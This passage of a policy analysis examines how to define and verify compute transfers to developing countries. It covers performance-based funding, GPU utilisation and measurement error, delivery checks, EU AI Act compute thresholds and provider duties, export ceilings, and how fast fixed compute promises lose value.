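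In the other version, the recipient does the work and the sponsor pays as the recipient reaches agreed milestones. One option in the United Nations report, performance-based grants, works this way and is modelled on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. That fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. National bodies design and run the programmes, independent experts review the proposals, and an inspector general checks for misuse. The fund ties its payments to targets set in advance and to proper use of the money.

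An AI version might begin with a country's proposal for a farming advice service in its main language. Independent reviewers would agree on milestones, such as a working trial, then 90% correct answers in a test marked by local agronomists, then 100,000 weekly users for six months. The fund would pay part of the grant at the start and the rest as the country met each milestone. Only a unit based on results would let the country choose between rented chips, its own chips and someone else's model, and switch halfway through.

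The UN report describes this approach as particularly suitable for national AI strategies and for building institutions. For data centres and other large infrastructure, it recommends bonds instead, which raise money at the start against donors' promises to pay later. It adds that traditional grants give countries at the lowest tier more predictable funding, which they need for long-term planning. So although the report proposes paying for results, it doesn't suggest using them to measure every transfer of compute.

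### Can anyone measure the results fairly?

Benchmarks are appealing milestones because they produce a number quickly, but they are easy to game once money depends on them. A team can train its model on the published questions, or run the test twenty times and submit the best score. Secret questions and a single supervised attempt would prevent most of this.

Even an honest score can mislead if the test differs from the recipient's work. In the medical comparison described earlier, the larger models' average lead grew from 8.7 to 13.4 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer choices. People who call a health advice line don't supply answer choices, so a multiple-choice score could understate the difference between two models. A trial on the recipient's own work would be a better test, although it takes longer and someone has to mark it.

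Results also depend on conditions the agreement doesn't cover. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study they cite found that 47% of city residents had internet access, compared with 12% of people in rural areas. A farming service could give good advice and still miss its target for weekly users because most farmers can't access it. A lack of skilled engineers or steady electricity could have the same effect. If the fund then withholds the next payment, it takes money from the countries with the worst conditions, which it was set up to help. It could reduce this problem by setting targets relative to each country's starting point and paying for connectivity first.

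Milestones can also encourage the wrong work. A fund that paid for each pilot would get more pilots, but the UN report warns that having many pilots without a way to expand the good ones can hold back progress.

Even when a result is real, the transfer may not have caused it. India's government reports 62 AI prototypes and 20 systems in use in public institutions, but ANI attributes them to 11 hackathons and innovation challenges, not to the subsidised GPU-hours. Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of systems would therefore give a precise but meaningless figure for the compute used per system.

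The UN report makes a similar unsupported inference about a German training course for officials. It states that over 87% of graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months, and treats this as proof that the training works. Governments probably send officials on such a course because they already plan to write a strategy. Measuring how much the course contributed would require comparing these countries with similar ones that sent nobody.

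The parties may disagree about whether a project succeeded. Sarvam, an Indian company with preferential access to GPUs, launched its own models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, then announced a service for running open-weight models, including several from China. This set off a dispute about whether a subsidised company should build a business on foreign models. Sarvam had already delivered two models if the aim was to produce Indian ones, but the new service might do more if the aim was to give Indian businesses cheap AI. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, argue that India should judge its progress by the depth of its AI industry, not by the computing it allocates. That is a sensible aim for a government, but an auditor would struggle to decide when the industry was deep enough to justify releasing a payment.

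If more countries qualify than a Global Fund can afford to help at first, it could choose the first group by lottery. Comparing that group with the countries still waiting would give better evidence of what the help caused, though with perhaps a dozen countries in each group, only a large effect would be detectable. In the meantime, the fund could base its payments on GPU-hours actually used, which a country can influence much more directly than the size of its AI industry.

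## How accurately each quantity can be measured and checked

A fund that pays for GPU-hours used needs someone to measure the use and a reason to trust the measurement. Every other unit raises the same problem to some degree. A count of the chips in a shipment has almost no error, but a figure for training compute depends heavily on utilisation, which often only the people running the machines know.

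### How much utilisation varies

The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example deliver between 0.6 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 20% to 50% utilisation. The total passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 32%, so whether the gift exceeds the threshold depends on the utilisation assumed.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range of hardware utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%. Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s, which is unusually high.

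Utilisation was much lower in the case closest to a transfer recipient. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes how a Turkish team with a EuroHPC access grant trained legal language models on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. Average utilisation in five runs on 200 or 400 H100s ranged from 15.7% to 19.7%. The medians were slightly higher, at 18.7% to 20.7%, because they filter out pauses for saving and testing the model.

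In its largest run, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 271 billion tokens, which takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A sponsor who assumed 50% utilisation, as the European Commission does in its examples, would have promised about 3,650 GPU-hours. At the team's reported speed, the run took about 11,700 GPU-hours, so the sponsor would have covered less than a third of it.

Well-funded companies can have low utilisation too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open-weight model on 6,144 GB300 GPUs. Utilisation was 21% when the main run was going smoothly and 18% when the slow periods after restarts were included. In later training on longer documents, the median fell to 13.7% and then 7.7%. Part of that drop occurs because Reflection AI uses the simple formula, which undercounts the work on long documents.

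The table applies these rates to the 1,000-chip year. The Beam figures are only a rough guide, because a GB300 is a different chip.

| Training run or assumption | Utilisation | 1,000 H100s for one year (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish legal models | 15.7–19.7% | 4.9–6.1 |
| Beam, main run | 18–21% | 5.6–6.5 |
| Assumption in the earlier example | 35% | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 38–43% | 11.9–13.4 |
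| Commission's examples | 50% | 15.6 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 56% | 17.5 |

For a team new to large training runs, 20% looks like a safer planning figure than 35%. Good engineers can raise that figure. Reflection AI, for example, cut the time per training step by 10% by replacing one software component that was slowing the chips' communications. A sponsor could sometimes add more computing by lending an engineer than by sending extra chips.

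Some chips may also not be used for the main job. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for training and kept the rest as spares, which ran less urgent work. A recipient that did the same would train on about 889 of its 1,000 chips.

### A percentage of what?

Teams calculate utilisation against different peak speeds. The 56% in *Deep Ignorance* is based on Nvidia's stated peak for the H100, 989 trillion operations per second. The same run's utilisation would be 70% against 794.5 trillion, which an engineering handbook gives as the most an H100 can achieve in practice. Reflection AI's 21% is based on a peak of 2,250 trillion for its GPUs, and would be 19% against the 2,500 trillion used earlier for a GB300 GPU.

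The number format can distort the percentage even more. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, and notes that the result can exceed 100%. This is reasonable for comparing training speeds, but a contract that required "40% utilisation" would mean little unless it also specified the number format.

A chip's speed in a particular machine can also differ from the speed on its data sheet. In a test that ran one large multiplication of two grids of numbers, *LLMQ* (2025) measured about 270 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's L40S, three-quarters of the advertised 362 trillion. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, reached about 70% of its advertised speed, while two gaming cards reached 103% and 108% of theirs. TPP, the export-control score, uses advertised speeds, so it would not reflect these differences.

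Data-centre software often uses "GPU utilisation" differently, to mean the share of time a chip is running anything at all. A chip can score 100% on this measure while doing little arithmetic. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) applies the measure to Polaris, a research supercomputer, and finds that about 75% of jobs used their GPUs for half of their runtime or less. Each job had exclusive use of all four GPUs on every server it occupied, so no other job could use the idle ones. Counting only the hours with a job running would still include this idle time.

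*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reviews studies and industry reports whose estimates for whole clusters range from 5% to 50%. That range is too wide to support a standard discount on GPU-hours, and the estimates may not all measure the same thing. The paper also warns that a cluster can assign more of its GPUs to users without getting more useful work from them.

An agreement can avoid most of these arguments by naming a test job and the number of tokens per second the delivered machines must process. Both sides can then watch the test run without having to agree on a percentage.

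### Comparing two estimates of one run

The European Commission asks for estimates of training compute that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Developers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. For the 1,000-chip year, a 30% margin around 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to utilisation between about 25% and 46%. Someone who knows only that utilisation usually falls between 20% and 60% would need to run a trial on the actual cluster before they could meet that standard.

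A margin of error that is reasonable for reporting a figure can be too wide for a commitment, because a sponsor could deliver 30% less than it promised and still be within the margin. The agreement should make the promised figure a minimum.

Erben and colleagues recommend calculating training compute from both the hardware and the model, then comparing the results. They find that the two results are similar when developers disclose all the inputs, and differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. The simple formula causes little of the error. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation.

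Reflection AI published enough to try the comparison on Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens over 21.9 days. From the model, the total is:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

From the hardware, at 18% utilisation, it is:

6,144 × (21.9 × 86,400) × (2,250 × 10^12) × 0.18 ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware estimate is 41% higher than the model-based total. Lost time probably explains much of the gap, because the 18% utilisation figure covers only the steps the cluster executed, while the 21.9 days may also include crashes, reloading and repeated steps. Over the whole period, the model-based total implies utilisation of about 13%, which is the figure a sponsor needs if it pays for days of cluster time.

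Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. That threshold may be sensible for judging whether a company has lied, but it is much too loose for checking whether a donor has met its commitment, since a donor could deliver a fifth of the promised computation and still pass.

### Research that a single run leaves out

Even an accurate estimate of a training run covers only part of the computing that went into the model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final training runs at three companies with each company's total spending on computing for research and development.

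| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The final runs' shares of spending are therefore rough, especially for MiniMax. Its Hailuo 02 model accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of its final runs and could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

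The final training run for the 8-billion-parameter model would take 24 days on 1,000 H100s. The whole project would take 106 days on the same chips if the final run used the same share of the project's total compute as MiniMax's did, or 250 days if it used the same share as OpenAI's.

A recipient should need much less, because these companies were developing new methods and running several projects at once, whereas a national team can follow a published recipe. Denain and Wu looked for evidence that companies further behind spend less on exploration, but only MiniMax fitted the pattern, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. Still, the shares suggest that a team may need more for trials and restarts than the quarter of its budget allowed in the earlier example.

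The allowance for experiments should be in GPU-hours, even if the final run's budget is in FLOP. Denain and Wu note that research tends to use chips less efficiently, with failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A FLOP allowance converted at the final run's utilisation would therefore provide too few GPU-hours.

### What surveys of national capacity miss

To say how much a programme has added, a sponsor needs to know what the country had before. Public surveys can help a little.

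The OECD maps where people can rent AI chips from commercial clouds. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports a 2023 pilot that found 187 cloud regions (each one or more data centres in the same area) in 39 economies, run by six companies. Thirteen OECD countries had cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had only chips suitable for running them. The OECD now collects the data automatically from seven companies' systems and ranks each location by the best chip available there. The top tier is for chips that can train models, the second for chips that can adapt them, and the third for chips that can only run them.

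The OECD acknowledges that this method shows whether a chip is available, not how many there are. A location with one H100 ranks as high as one with 100,000, and the A100 from 2020 is in the same tier as Nvidia's much faster B300. The survey also leaves out government clusters, so 1,000 H100s donated to a national computing centre wouldn't appear unless a cloud company in the survey rented them out. The survey is a good way to find countries where nobody can rent a suitable chip locally, but it can't measure how much compute a donor has added.

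For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled Epoch AI's dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. They estimate that these systems hold only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and that coverage varies by company, sector and type of chip.

Their entry rule is also a problem for small countries, because a system must have at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it starts operating. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s, so a new cluster needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to qualify. The gift of 1,000 would have been too small, even though it could have transformed computing in the recipient country.

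The Africa Compute Tracker is more likely to pick up a cluster of that size. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first open-source effort to compile data on the continent's high-performance computing. The paper came out in March 2026 and maps AI-ready systems as of September 2025. The researchers hope the map will encourage local operators to disclose more, and they want help finding installations they have missed. A blank area on the map could therefore mean that a country has no suitable computers or that nobody has reported them.

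None of these surveys gives a Global Fund the starting figure it needs for each country, so the fund would have to ask applicants for an inventory and check a sample.

### Delivery records and laboratory tests

Delivery records are the easiest evidence to collect, and a recipient can match serial numbers against them on arrival while revealing almost nothing about itself. But the records can't show whether the chips work or whether they are still in the country a year later.

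A laboratory can check the chips' performance. Under the January 2026 US rule on sales to China, a laboratory checks TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of external links in the United States before export. BIS bars any laboratory with a financial stake in a party to the sale.

A donor couldn't use this test unchanged, because BIS designed it to enforce a ceiling on performance. The laboratory must confirm that the chips perform "at or below" the stated specifications, so a chip slower than advertised passes. For a gift, the laboratory should confirm that the chips perform at or above the specifications, and the recipient should have a say in choosing the laboratory.

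A test before export can't detect damage in transit or a badly installed cluster, and it may be expensive. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% import duty when they enter the United States for testing. A test in the recipient's data centre would avoid sending the chips there, though some countries would need to bring in the expertise.

The test has little effect on the recipient's privacy, but the rule's other conditions are far more intrusive. The exporter must give BIS a description of the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and a list of planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Anyone who rents out the chips must also agree not to pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. These conditions reflect US security concerns about China. In an aid agreement, they would give the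 donor's government a say in who may use a public cluster and what happens to the models built there.

### Inspections and power readings

An inspector can count the chips, compare serial numbers and run a speed test like the one in *LLMQ*. These checks give the best evidence that a working cluster exists, but only for the day of the visit. For a promise that lasts several years, a few unannounced visits would be more useful than a single thorough one.

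On-site inspection intrudes on the recipient's sovereignty, especially if the same building holds tax or medical records. The recipient's own national auditor, or an inspector whom both sides accept, could inspect the site with access only to the donated machines.

Electricity readings are less intrusive. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate hours of use from energy consumption and compare the result with a developer's own figures. A meter that stays near zero for months would be strong evidence that nobody is using the chips, but a high reading can't show whether the chips are doing useful work.

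Satellite images and remote sensing can also help find large data centres. Erben and colleagues think this monitoring may be best kept as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud. A donor has little need for it if the recipient has agreed to a visit.

### Cloud records and developers' statements

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing. The hardware formula turns those hours into an estimate of the computing available to the customer. Erben and colleagues describe this as an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used the chips for other work or left them idle.

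A developer may under-report its computation to escape regulation, but in a transfer the greater risk is a donor who reports too much. An upper limit on what the donor's machines could have computed can expose an inflated claim, but it can't prove that the recipient got everything it was owed. If the donor is also the cloud provider, the recipient should keep its own logs to compare with the bill.

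The EU faces a legal problem in getting access to these records, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A transfer programme can deal with this more easily by making access a condition of the agreement. The agreement should also specify how detailed the records will be, since a log of every job could show a foreign company, and perhaps its government, what each ministry is working on. Monthly GPU-hours for each project would usually be enough.

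An outsider usually can't tell how many tokens a team trained on or how much of its time it spent on failed runs, so the developer has to supply such facts. Erben and colleagues propose that developers provide the cluster's specifications, the number format, utilisation from trial runs and the assumptions behind their estimate. Details of the model and its data are often more sensitive than hardware records, although a team that plans to publish its model loses less by disclosing them.

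Cross-checking these statements catches careless errors better than deliberate misstatements. If one team supplies all the figures, it can make them agree, and Erben and colleagues accept that only access to the hardware would provide direct proof. They also discuss chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read, but these were not available when they wrote in 2025. They would also put a permanent monitor inside the recipient's computers, which is a demanding condition to attach to a gift.

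A recipient normally has little reason to exaggerate what it has received, so its statement is better evidence of delivery than the donor's. But if the next payment depends on use, a team could run pointless jobs to keep its hours up. To detect this, the fund could compare a sample of the logs with the work the team produced.

### Errors and checks for each unit

| Unit | Typical error | Who can verify it | How a party could game it |
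|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Almost none on delivery | Recipient or auditor, from serial numbers | Send old or slow chips |
| TPP or H100-equivalents | None on paper, but four products reached 70% to 108% of their advertised speed in a simple test | Independent laboratory or recipient's engineers | Choose chips that score well in a number format the recipient won't use |
| Megawatts | Small for power, but computing per megawatt can differ more than threefold between chip generations | Electricity supplier or anyone with a meter | Send inefficient chips |
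| GPU-hours | Almost none for hours reserved, but often large for useful work | Cloud company and recipient, by comparing logs | Count idle hours or run pointless jobs |
| Training compute | Up to 30% under the EU's margin, and up to twofold if some inputs are guesses | Developer, with an upper limit from the cloud company | Assume high utilisation or pick the method with the larger total |
| Parameters | None for an open file, though a rounded name can be well off | Anyone with the file, but only the provider for a closed model | Supply a large, lightly trained model |
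| Cloud credits | None in dollars, but twofold or more in GPU-hours | Recipient, from the bill and price list | Value the gift at an inflated list price |
| Tokens | None in the count, but several-fold in the amount of text, depending on language | Provider and recipient, by comparing logs | Switch to a cheaper model |
| Results | Varies with the test, and the cause is often unclear | Independent assessors | Train on the test questions or set easy targets |

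## Whether thresholds written for regulation suit a transfer programme

A transfer agreement would avoid many disputes over method if it used a figure that already had official counting rules, such as a training-compute threshold set in law. Legislators have already agreed on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and large developers know it. Negotiators from fifty countries would probably accept an existing number more readily than they would agree on a new one.

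*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, suggests that a compute threshold could clarify when companies' obligations begin under laws and international codes that refer vaguely to "advanced systems". The United Nations' tiers of "basic" and "mid-scale" resources are similarly vague.

A recipient that stays below the EU's lines also avoids extra duties, which matters to a university whose whole AI team is four engineers.

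### Filters and allotments

The institute's article describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It selects some of the models that developers plan or build for closer examination. A transfer definition instead sets the amount of computing a country will receive. Once the sponsor has delivered that amount, the sponsor has no obligation to check whether it was enough.

A mistake in setting the threshold therefore has the opposite effect in a transfer programme. A regulatory threshold set too low catches harmless models. When the institute's article came out, more than 200 models had used over 10^23 FLOP, so a regulator that treated them all as potentially dangerous would have burdened their developers and created too much paperwork for itself. EU law allows errors in either direction to be corrected at its 10^25 FLOP threshold. A developer can argue that its model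 shouldn't be included despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it.

A floor set too low leaves a country without useful capacity. Suppose an agreement promised each country 10^23 FLOP, on the reasoning that training a small general-purpose model takes roughly that much. A sponsor with 1,000 H100s could deliver that in a little over three days at 35% utilisation, then take the chips back.

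Using the higher EU figure, 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $8 million to $32 million per country at the H100 prices used earlier. Giving that much to all 92 vulnerable countries the UN has in mind would cost roughly $750 million to $3 billion, which could use up the whole Global Fund. Most of those countries would have little use for such a large training budget. Lawmakers chose both figures to sort models, not to estimate what a country needs, so neither is a mistake in the law.

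Gifts also undermine the argument that only developers with plenty of money will cross a threshold. A university with donated chips could cross it with no money for lawyers or safety testers.

### The same gift under two rules

The donor's 1,000 H100s would have fallen within the small-order exception of the former US export rule. But if the recipient used them to train a single model at 35% utilisation, the model would reach the EU's compute threshold for the most capable models after about 334 days.

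Both results can be right because the export exception counted the hardware an owner received in a year, regardless of how it was used, while the EU counts the operations used to train one model, no matter who owns the chips or how long training takes. The table shows how the results change with use, assuming 35% utilisation unless otherwise stated.

| Hardware and use | Former US small-order exception | EU line of 10^25 FLOP |
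|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s train one model for a year | Within | Just above, at 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The same, at 20% utilisation | Within | Below, at 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 H100s train 15 small models in a year | Within | Each far below, at 7.2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 H100s only run existing models for a year | Within | Adds nothing to any model's total |
| 2,000 H100s train one model for 24 days | Above | Below, at 1.4 × 10^24 |

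The recipient at 20% utilisation could still cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP later. The European Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the total keeps growing if the team keeps training into a second year. At that rate, the total would reach the threshold after about 19 months.

An agreement that described the gift as "below regulatory thresholds" would therefore be unclear. The parties would have to say which threshold they meant and what the recipient planned to do with the chips.

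### What happens if a recipient crosses the EU line

EU duties apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based and even if the model is free. A recipient that uses its model only for a farming service in its own country will normally have no EU duties.

National teams often want to publish their models, though, and the Commission's list of ways a model can enter the market includes uploading it to a public repository. Offering it through a website or mobile app can also count. The legal definition refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which may give a ministry or university grounds to argue that it is exempt. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment.

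In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned companies that keeping a model in-house does not guarantee exemption either. Under the guidelines, internal use is covered if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A foreign ministry that used its model to decide passport applications from citizens living in France might be covered.

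The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A sponsor doesn't become the provider just by supplying chips. The recipient is the provider even if the sponsor's engineers train the model, as long as they do so on the recipient's behalf and the recipient releases the model as its own. In a joint project, the coordinator is usually the provider, so five universities that share a donated cluster should decide who coordinates before they publish anything.

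The table sets out the main duties for a provider outside the EU, as the European Commission describes them.

| Duty | Below 10^25 FLOP, open licence | Below 10^25 FLOP, other licence | Above 10^25 FLOP, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
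| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A recipient that planned to release its model openly loses the most by crossing the threshold, because it takes on every duty in the last three rows at once. It may also have to notify the Commission before training starts, because a provider must do so within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

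*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a public university the limit would almost certainly be €15 million, which could be more than the donated computing was worth.

The recipient can ask the Commission to accept that its model isn't among the most advanced. It would have a reasonable case, because the Commission considers benchmark results and how far a model exceeds the threshold, and a model trained with all the donated compute would exceed it by only 9%. But the recipient has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while it waits for an answer. The Commission also doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category.

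The other way to avoid a provider's obligations is to keep the model off the EU market. If the recipient gives its model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the recipient is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. Doing so would protect the recipient, but citizens living in Europe could no longer use the model.

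### Conditions that a donor attaches

A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its provider publishes the parameters along with information on the model's design and use. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require large users to obtain a separate licence. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access, for example by offering the model only through a paid website, but it may sell optional support.

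A donor's conditions could create duties under these rules that neither side expected. Suppose a donor allows only non-commercial use of any model trained on its chips. To comply, the recipient would have to put that restriction in its own licence. It would then have to prepare technical documents for the EU and appoint a representative there, even for a fairly small model. Lawyers should compare the gift's conditions with the planned licence before either side signs.

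### Adapting someone else's model

Most recipients will adapt an existing model, and EU law is much less demanding for them. Under the one-third rule, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects this to happen only "in exceptional circumstances". Even then, recipients need to document only the modification and its new training data.

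The threshold is relative to the original training compute because a given amount of new text takes more compute to process on a larger model. A fixed threshold would let people change small models a great deal while restricting much lighter changes to large ones. Under the relative threshold, the same amount of further training compute can have a different legal status depending on the starting model. Further training with 10^24 FLOP would exceed a third of the original compute for the 8-billion-parameter example model, but not for a model originally trained with 10^25 FLOP.

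If the recipient doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace that figure with one of the EU's two thresholds:

- If the original is in the systemic-risk category, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would take about 111 days to reach at 35% utilisation.
- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about 27 hours.

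Twenty-seven hours is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on almost 700 billion more tokens. The local-language adaptation in the earlier example used 50 billion, so a ministry can be fairly confident that adapting a model on that scale won't make it a provider. A team planning months of extra training should ask the original developer for the figure, especially if the model is in the systemic-risk category, because a team that crosses the limit there takes on the safety duties too.

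The rule would be a poor way to budget compute for adaptation. A third of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model is 100 times what the local-language project needs, and a country could claim a larger allowance by choosing a model that took more compute to train.

### Supplying compute below the frontier

Regulatory thresholds may be better suited to setting ceilings on transfers, since a regulator and a cautious exporter both worry about too much computing power in one place. Egan (2025) argues for a ceiling in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group. She wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the largest clusters and the most advanced training, while American companies supply "subfrontier" compute to partners around the world.

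Her reasons are mainly strategic. The most capable models may have unexpected military uses, so she wants them developed only where the United States trusts the hosts. But if the United States refuses to sell, partners may turn to China or build their own supply chain. She argues that generous supply below the frontier would reduce both risks. This supply could include cloud credits for universities, governments and charities, and finished applications in fields such as medicine and farming.

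In comments on the former export rule, CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) similarly recommended keeping limits like the rule's caps on countries that could overtake the United States, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But it would let small quantities of chips flow easily to other countries.

This approach would leave plenty of room for a small recipient. Egan cites an estimate of 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI trained on a cluster of 200,000 chips and released in July 2025. That is nearly 60 times the compute the 1,000 donated H100s could provide in a year.

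Larger deals show how hard it is to define "subfrontier" as a number. Egan describes a reported plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Abu Dhabi company G42. After two years, G42 would have as many chips as the cluster used to train Grok 4. Whether that is below the frontier depends on what American companies have built by then and on whether G42 connects its chips into one cluster.

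A ceiling on hardware also limits countries that don't train models. If the example chatbot needs 110 H100s to serve 10 million people, it needs about 2,200 to serve 200 million. A cap of 1,699 H100s, the annual allowance under the former small-order exception, would rule out the larger service, even though it only runs a small model that anyone can download. A ceiling on training compute would avoid that problem, but the supplier would then need to know what the recipient was training.

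### The self-determination objection

A ceiling lets the supplier decide how far another country may go. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has said that his country "must dare to make things happen" instead of waiting for AI from abroad. Egan reports that Brazil's AI plan sets aside $300 million to build a high-performance AI computer and develop the country's own processors. She also describes the Dutch parliament's support for a national cloud and Gulf states' efforts to secure computing that they control.

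Some of her arguments would worry a recipient more than reassure it. She warns that reliance on Chinese infrastructure exposes a country to pressure from Beijing, but a country that relies on American infrastructure has a similar reason to worry about Washington. She compares leadership in AI with American influence over the global financial system, which helped the United States cut Iranian banks off from international payments. She also lists less demand for "sovereign" computing as a benefit of sharing.

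Egan's main answer to concerns about sovereignty is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, so that even the cloud company can't read it. That is a good answer for a health ministry worried about patient records, but it doesn't stop the supplier from ending the service or refusing to sell more chips.

How much the objection matters depends on the recipient. A country that wants 110 chips for a health advice line is unlikely to reach a frontier-based ceiling for years, and losing the service is a greater risk to it. For Brazil or India, the ceiling could block a national plan. The term "subfrontier" does not guarantee either kind of country a useful amount of compute, since even ten chips are below the frontier. A recipient that accepts a ceiling should therefore ask for a guaranteed minimum in the same agreement.

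### Testing the ceiling against the critics of thresholds

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, argues that training compute is a poor measure of both a model's ability and its risk. It warns that developers could make their models more capable while keeping them below a threshold.

Cohere's evidence suggests that recipients can do a lot with modest computing. This is a serious problem if the purpose of a ceiling is to prevent them from having any capable model. It is less of a problem for Egan's proposal, because she accepts that any given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce and spreads, and mainly wants to preserve the leaders' advantage in developing the next one. The evidence may even reassure recipients.

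Cohere's point about language is more troubling for transfers. Multilingual models tend to need more compute for each added language, so a single threshold can burden them unfairly. Cohere has an interest in this argument because it builds such models, but the arithmetic supports it. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches the EU's threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, and a country with many languages has to fit all of them into those tokens. A transfer ceiling set at the EU's threshold would force the country to drop languages, use less text for each or train a smaller model.

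Cohere also warns that compute is hard to measure across a model's life when several groups work on the model. Transfer programmes will often work this way, with a company training the original model, a regional laboratory adding languages and a ministry adapting the result. The one-third rule gives each group a fairly simple legal test, but a ceiling on the finished model would require someone to collect and add up every group's compute figures.

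According to the Institute for Law and AI's article, an imprecise filter is acceptable because closer checks can follow. A developer that crosses the EU's threshold can usually continue if it meets the extra duties. A fixed cap in a transfer programme, however, stops the recipient without anyone examining what it plans to do. A government can therefore reasonably accept the EU's threshold and still object to a cap at the same number.

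A transfer agreement could use thresholds to trigger a review, as the article recommends. Small gifts would go ahead automatically, while a larger cluster would prompt a discussion of security and likely uses. If a recipient planned a training run close to 10^25 FLOP, the sponsor would pay for legal advice and safety testing before the run began. The agreement would still need a separate figure for how much computing the country will receive.

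## How fast a fixed figure loses its meaning

If an agreement promises a country 1,000 H100s, that number will be the same three years later, but by then the chips will do more and will equal a much smaller fraction of the compute that the leading companies use.

### The same chips after three years

A widely quoted estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years the same cluster could match what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start (3 × 3 × 3). The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 24 days to train, and a model of equal ability would then take about 21 hours.

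Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, so the cluster's share of such a run falls by a factor of 64 (4 × 4 × 4) to 125 (5 × 5 × 5) over three years. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly below the estimate Egan cites. That is 46 times what the donated cluster can do in a year. After three more years of growth, the largest run would be 2,900 to 5,700 times the cluster's annual output.

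The gain in efficiency doesn't make up for the falling share, because the leading companies use the better methods too. A 27-fold gain on both sides leaves the share just as small.

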